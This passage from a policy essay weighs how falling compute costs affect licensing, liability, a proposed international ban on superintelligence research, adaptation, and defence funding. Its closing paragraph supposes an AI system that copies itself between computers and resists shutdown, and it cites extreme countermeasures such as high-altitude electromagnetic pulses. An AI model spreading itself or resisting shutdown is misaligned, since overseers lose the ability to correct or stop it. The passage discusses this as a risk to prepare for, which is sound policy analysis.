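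Licensing works best when applicants are few and easy to find. As costs fall, a licensing agency must either exempt small developers, some of whom will by then have dangerous capabilities, or process applications from thousands of people who pose no risk. It also has to find those who don't apply. Inspectors can check a pathogen laboratory's equipment and supplies, but someone who fine-tunes a model may have only a laptop. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of mid-November 2026, Congress had passed no law creating broad powers to regulate AI.

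Under liability law, people harmed by a model can sue its developer or user, and the prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to be careful. Nobody has to apply for permission, and no official has to decide in advance which projects are dangerous. Courts must still decide who caused the harm, which is difficult if a criminal has modified a model that thousands of people downloaded.

Liability is a weak deterrent when a developer could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a project has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $10 million. A company with $50 million in assets can lose at most $50 million, so its own expected loss is $50,000. A student with $5,000 in savings has an expected loss of $5. Cheap computing therefore weakens liability by moving dangerous work to people with few assets. A government could require developers to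 buy insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect their work, but the student would have to know about the requirement and obey it.

The EU has gone further than the US on liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially, which probably includes much of what small AI developers publish. In the US, Newsroom America carried a notice on 23 November that a White House task force had made recommendations on liability for cyberattacks.

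### An international ban on some AI research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the US and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks highly capable AI could cause human extinction. People could keep using today's models, but the coalition would limit the size of training runs and ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

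MIRI's proposal sets low limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight proposals for international AI agreements, reports that it would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²². It would also limit further training of finished models to 10²³ FLOP and regulate any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which would fill two ordinary servers. At the first section's rental price, the prohibited runs start at about $1.4 million and the regulated ones at $14,000. Two other proposals would prohibit training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, so even people who want binding limits disagree by a factor of a thousand about where to set them.

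MIRI's proposal would restrict research as well as compute because a limit on compute alone wouldn't last. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and the requirement falls 6× a year, developers could train its equivalent within the proposal's 10²⁴ FLOP limit after about two years and seven months, or after 13 months if the requirement falls 60× a year. Peter Barnett, a co-author of the proposal, argues in *The Closing Window* that governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research.

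The limit on compute might slow the research too, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) collected past algorithmic improvements and calculated how many would have been possible under various caps. It concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, because many improvements took little compute. But the compute used has been growing. If that continues, the median improvement that needs a significant amount of compute would take about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, so a cap at MIRI's level might by then have more effect.

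In participating countries, a research ban would cover private companies and individuals as well as people with grants, but it would be very hard to verify. A data centre uses a lot of electricity and appears on satellite images, but a better training method may begin as a few lines of code. *The Closing Window* suggests tracking AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can currently advance the most capable models, so if a government recruited many of them into a secret programme, others might notice. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and governments may not admit inspectors to classified programmes. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, monitoring human researchers will achieve much less.

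Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the US and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. That precedent is encouraging for data centres but less so for research, because the inspectors were counting physical objects such as missiles. Szilard's attempt to keep fission research secret is a closer comparison, and it failed when a single laboratory published its results. Similarly, if one country outside an agreement on AI research published a better algorithm, everyone else could use it.

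The proposal would also restrict a great deal of ordinary science. A method that trains dangerous models with less compute usually does the same for useful ones, including models that universities and hospitals can barely afford. Barnett wants the restrictions to focus on general-purpose capabilities, but officials would have to decide which research counts. Goertzel's objection that nobody can clearly separate narrow AI from AGI applies here too. In the US, a ban on publishing code might face a constitutional challenge, given the 1996 ruling on encryption.

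Surveillance would probably have to increase as computing got cheaper. Governments would first monitor large data centres, then smaller groups of chips, and perhaps internet traffic that might come from a training run spread over several sites. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were eventually enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. MIRI proposes slowing the research before this happens. That makes sense if the danger is human extinction and a ban on the research works. If the ban worked only partly, people would lose some of their freedom and privacy while the dangerous research continued elsewhere.

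Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. Governments could still take some of the preliminary steps, such as locating AI chips and developing ways to monitor them. These steps would also be useful for weaker regulation.

### Preparing for capabilities to spread

The measures discussed so far are meant to affect who obtains a dangerous capability or the means to act on it. Bernardi and colleagues argue that governments should also work on adaptation, their term for reducing the harm a capability does once people have it. They compare this to climate policy, which can involve cutting emissions or building flood defences. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimates that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues think most effort on advanced AI has gone into controlling the technology.

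They divide adaptation into three kinds. For the earlier example of a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a weapons company, these would work as follows:

- Avoidance makes the attack harder or less attractive to attempt. The company could hide its employees' contact details, and the government could make punishment more likely.
- Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed. The company could train its staff to recognise such emails, and give only a few people access to sensitive files, with a colleague's approval each time.
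- Remedy limits the damage after the attack has succeeded. The company could keep some false documents on its servers, so that a state that bought the stolen files couldn't be sure which were real.

The same approach applies to larger attacks. If someone uses AI to shut down a power station, spare capacity and a plan for rapid repairs reduce the damage, and a compensation scheme helps the people affected. These measures work equally well whether a criminal trained his own model, a spy stole one or a company lost control of one, and they don't depend on identifying the attacker.

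Adaptation also lets people keep the benefits of open models. A better vaccine hinders nobody, while restricting the virology information in a model may hinder students and doctors as well as terrorists. This makes adaptation easier to defend in a free society than most of the controls above, though some adaptations, such as hiding employees' contact details and requiring extra approvals, are also inconvenient.

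Falling costs affect adaptation mainly by leaving less time for it. Defenders can prepare while the large developers are ahead, as some software makers already do with early access to models that find flaws. Open models are often only a few months to a year behind. That is probably long enough for a software maker to repair a flaw, but it may be too short for a hospital with old equipment and no security staff to install the update.

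The lead is also useless if nobody outside the company knows about the capability. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments require developers to report their models' capabilities and any incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. Its main reason is that governments need this information to know when to restrict development, but defenders need it just as much.

Biological defences take longer, so governments have to build them before they know exactly what they will face. Gronvall calls DNA screening only one of many tools, and wants more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals for a pandemic, whether natural or deliberate. This spending would be worthwhile even without an attack. Lloyd (2026) argues in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* that AI's potential to expand the available defences deserves at least as much attention as its threat to biosecurity.

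### What funders can do for defence

A funder that refuses to pay for dangerous research affects only people who want its money, but by paying for defences it can also protect the public from people who don't want its money. Funding defences may be the best use of public research money as computing gets cheaper, and it doesn't require the funder to know who the dangerous researchers are.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, offered $29.5 million in prizes for AI systems that find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. In the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA asked the finalists to publish their systems so that organisations too small to enter a contest or get early access to a company's best model could use them.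 Cheaper computing helps defenders in this case because checking and repairing a program costs less each year.

Much larger sums are now available. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to technical work on "AI resilience", meaning protection against the risks of AI. It did not say how it would divide the money between the two or how quickly it would spend it. The foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI, so it may be tempted to favour defences that make it easier for the company to release its models.

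Some useful, inexpensive work lacks people to do it. Monrad and colleagues write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop DNA machines, although their own goals for 2030 depend on that work. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on other points in the supply chain where someone could notice misuse, such as automated laboratories and companies that run experiments for clients. A customer who orders harmless-looking DNA from one company and experiments from another might seem suspicious only to someone who saw both orders.

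Companies could pay for more of these measures themselves. The policy framework that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 devotes one of its two parts to helping society withstand biological and cyber threats, according to the Congressional Research Service. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a general way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards. That should make OpenAI's service safer, but it doesn't affect models that people run on their own computers.

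Defence is often much more expensive than attack, because an attacker needs only one unprotected hospital while the defenders have to protect all of them. If a harmful model becomes ten times cheaper to build each year and the defence against it costs the same, a government will eventually be unable to pay for a separate defence against every new threat. It would have to choose defences that work against many threats at once, such as stronger hospitals, and accept that some attacks will succeed.

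For some harms, there may be no affordable defence. A new poison may have no antidote, and giving everyone protective clothing in case somebody uses it would be prohibitively expensive. An AI system that could copy itself between computers and resist being shut down might be even harder to deal with. *The Closing Window* cites a RAND report on extreme ways to stop one, such as setting off electromagnetic pulses high above the ground or shutting down the internet. These measures would do enormous damage to everyone who depends on electronics, and they might still fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses.
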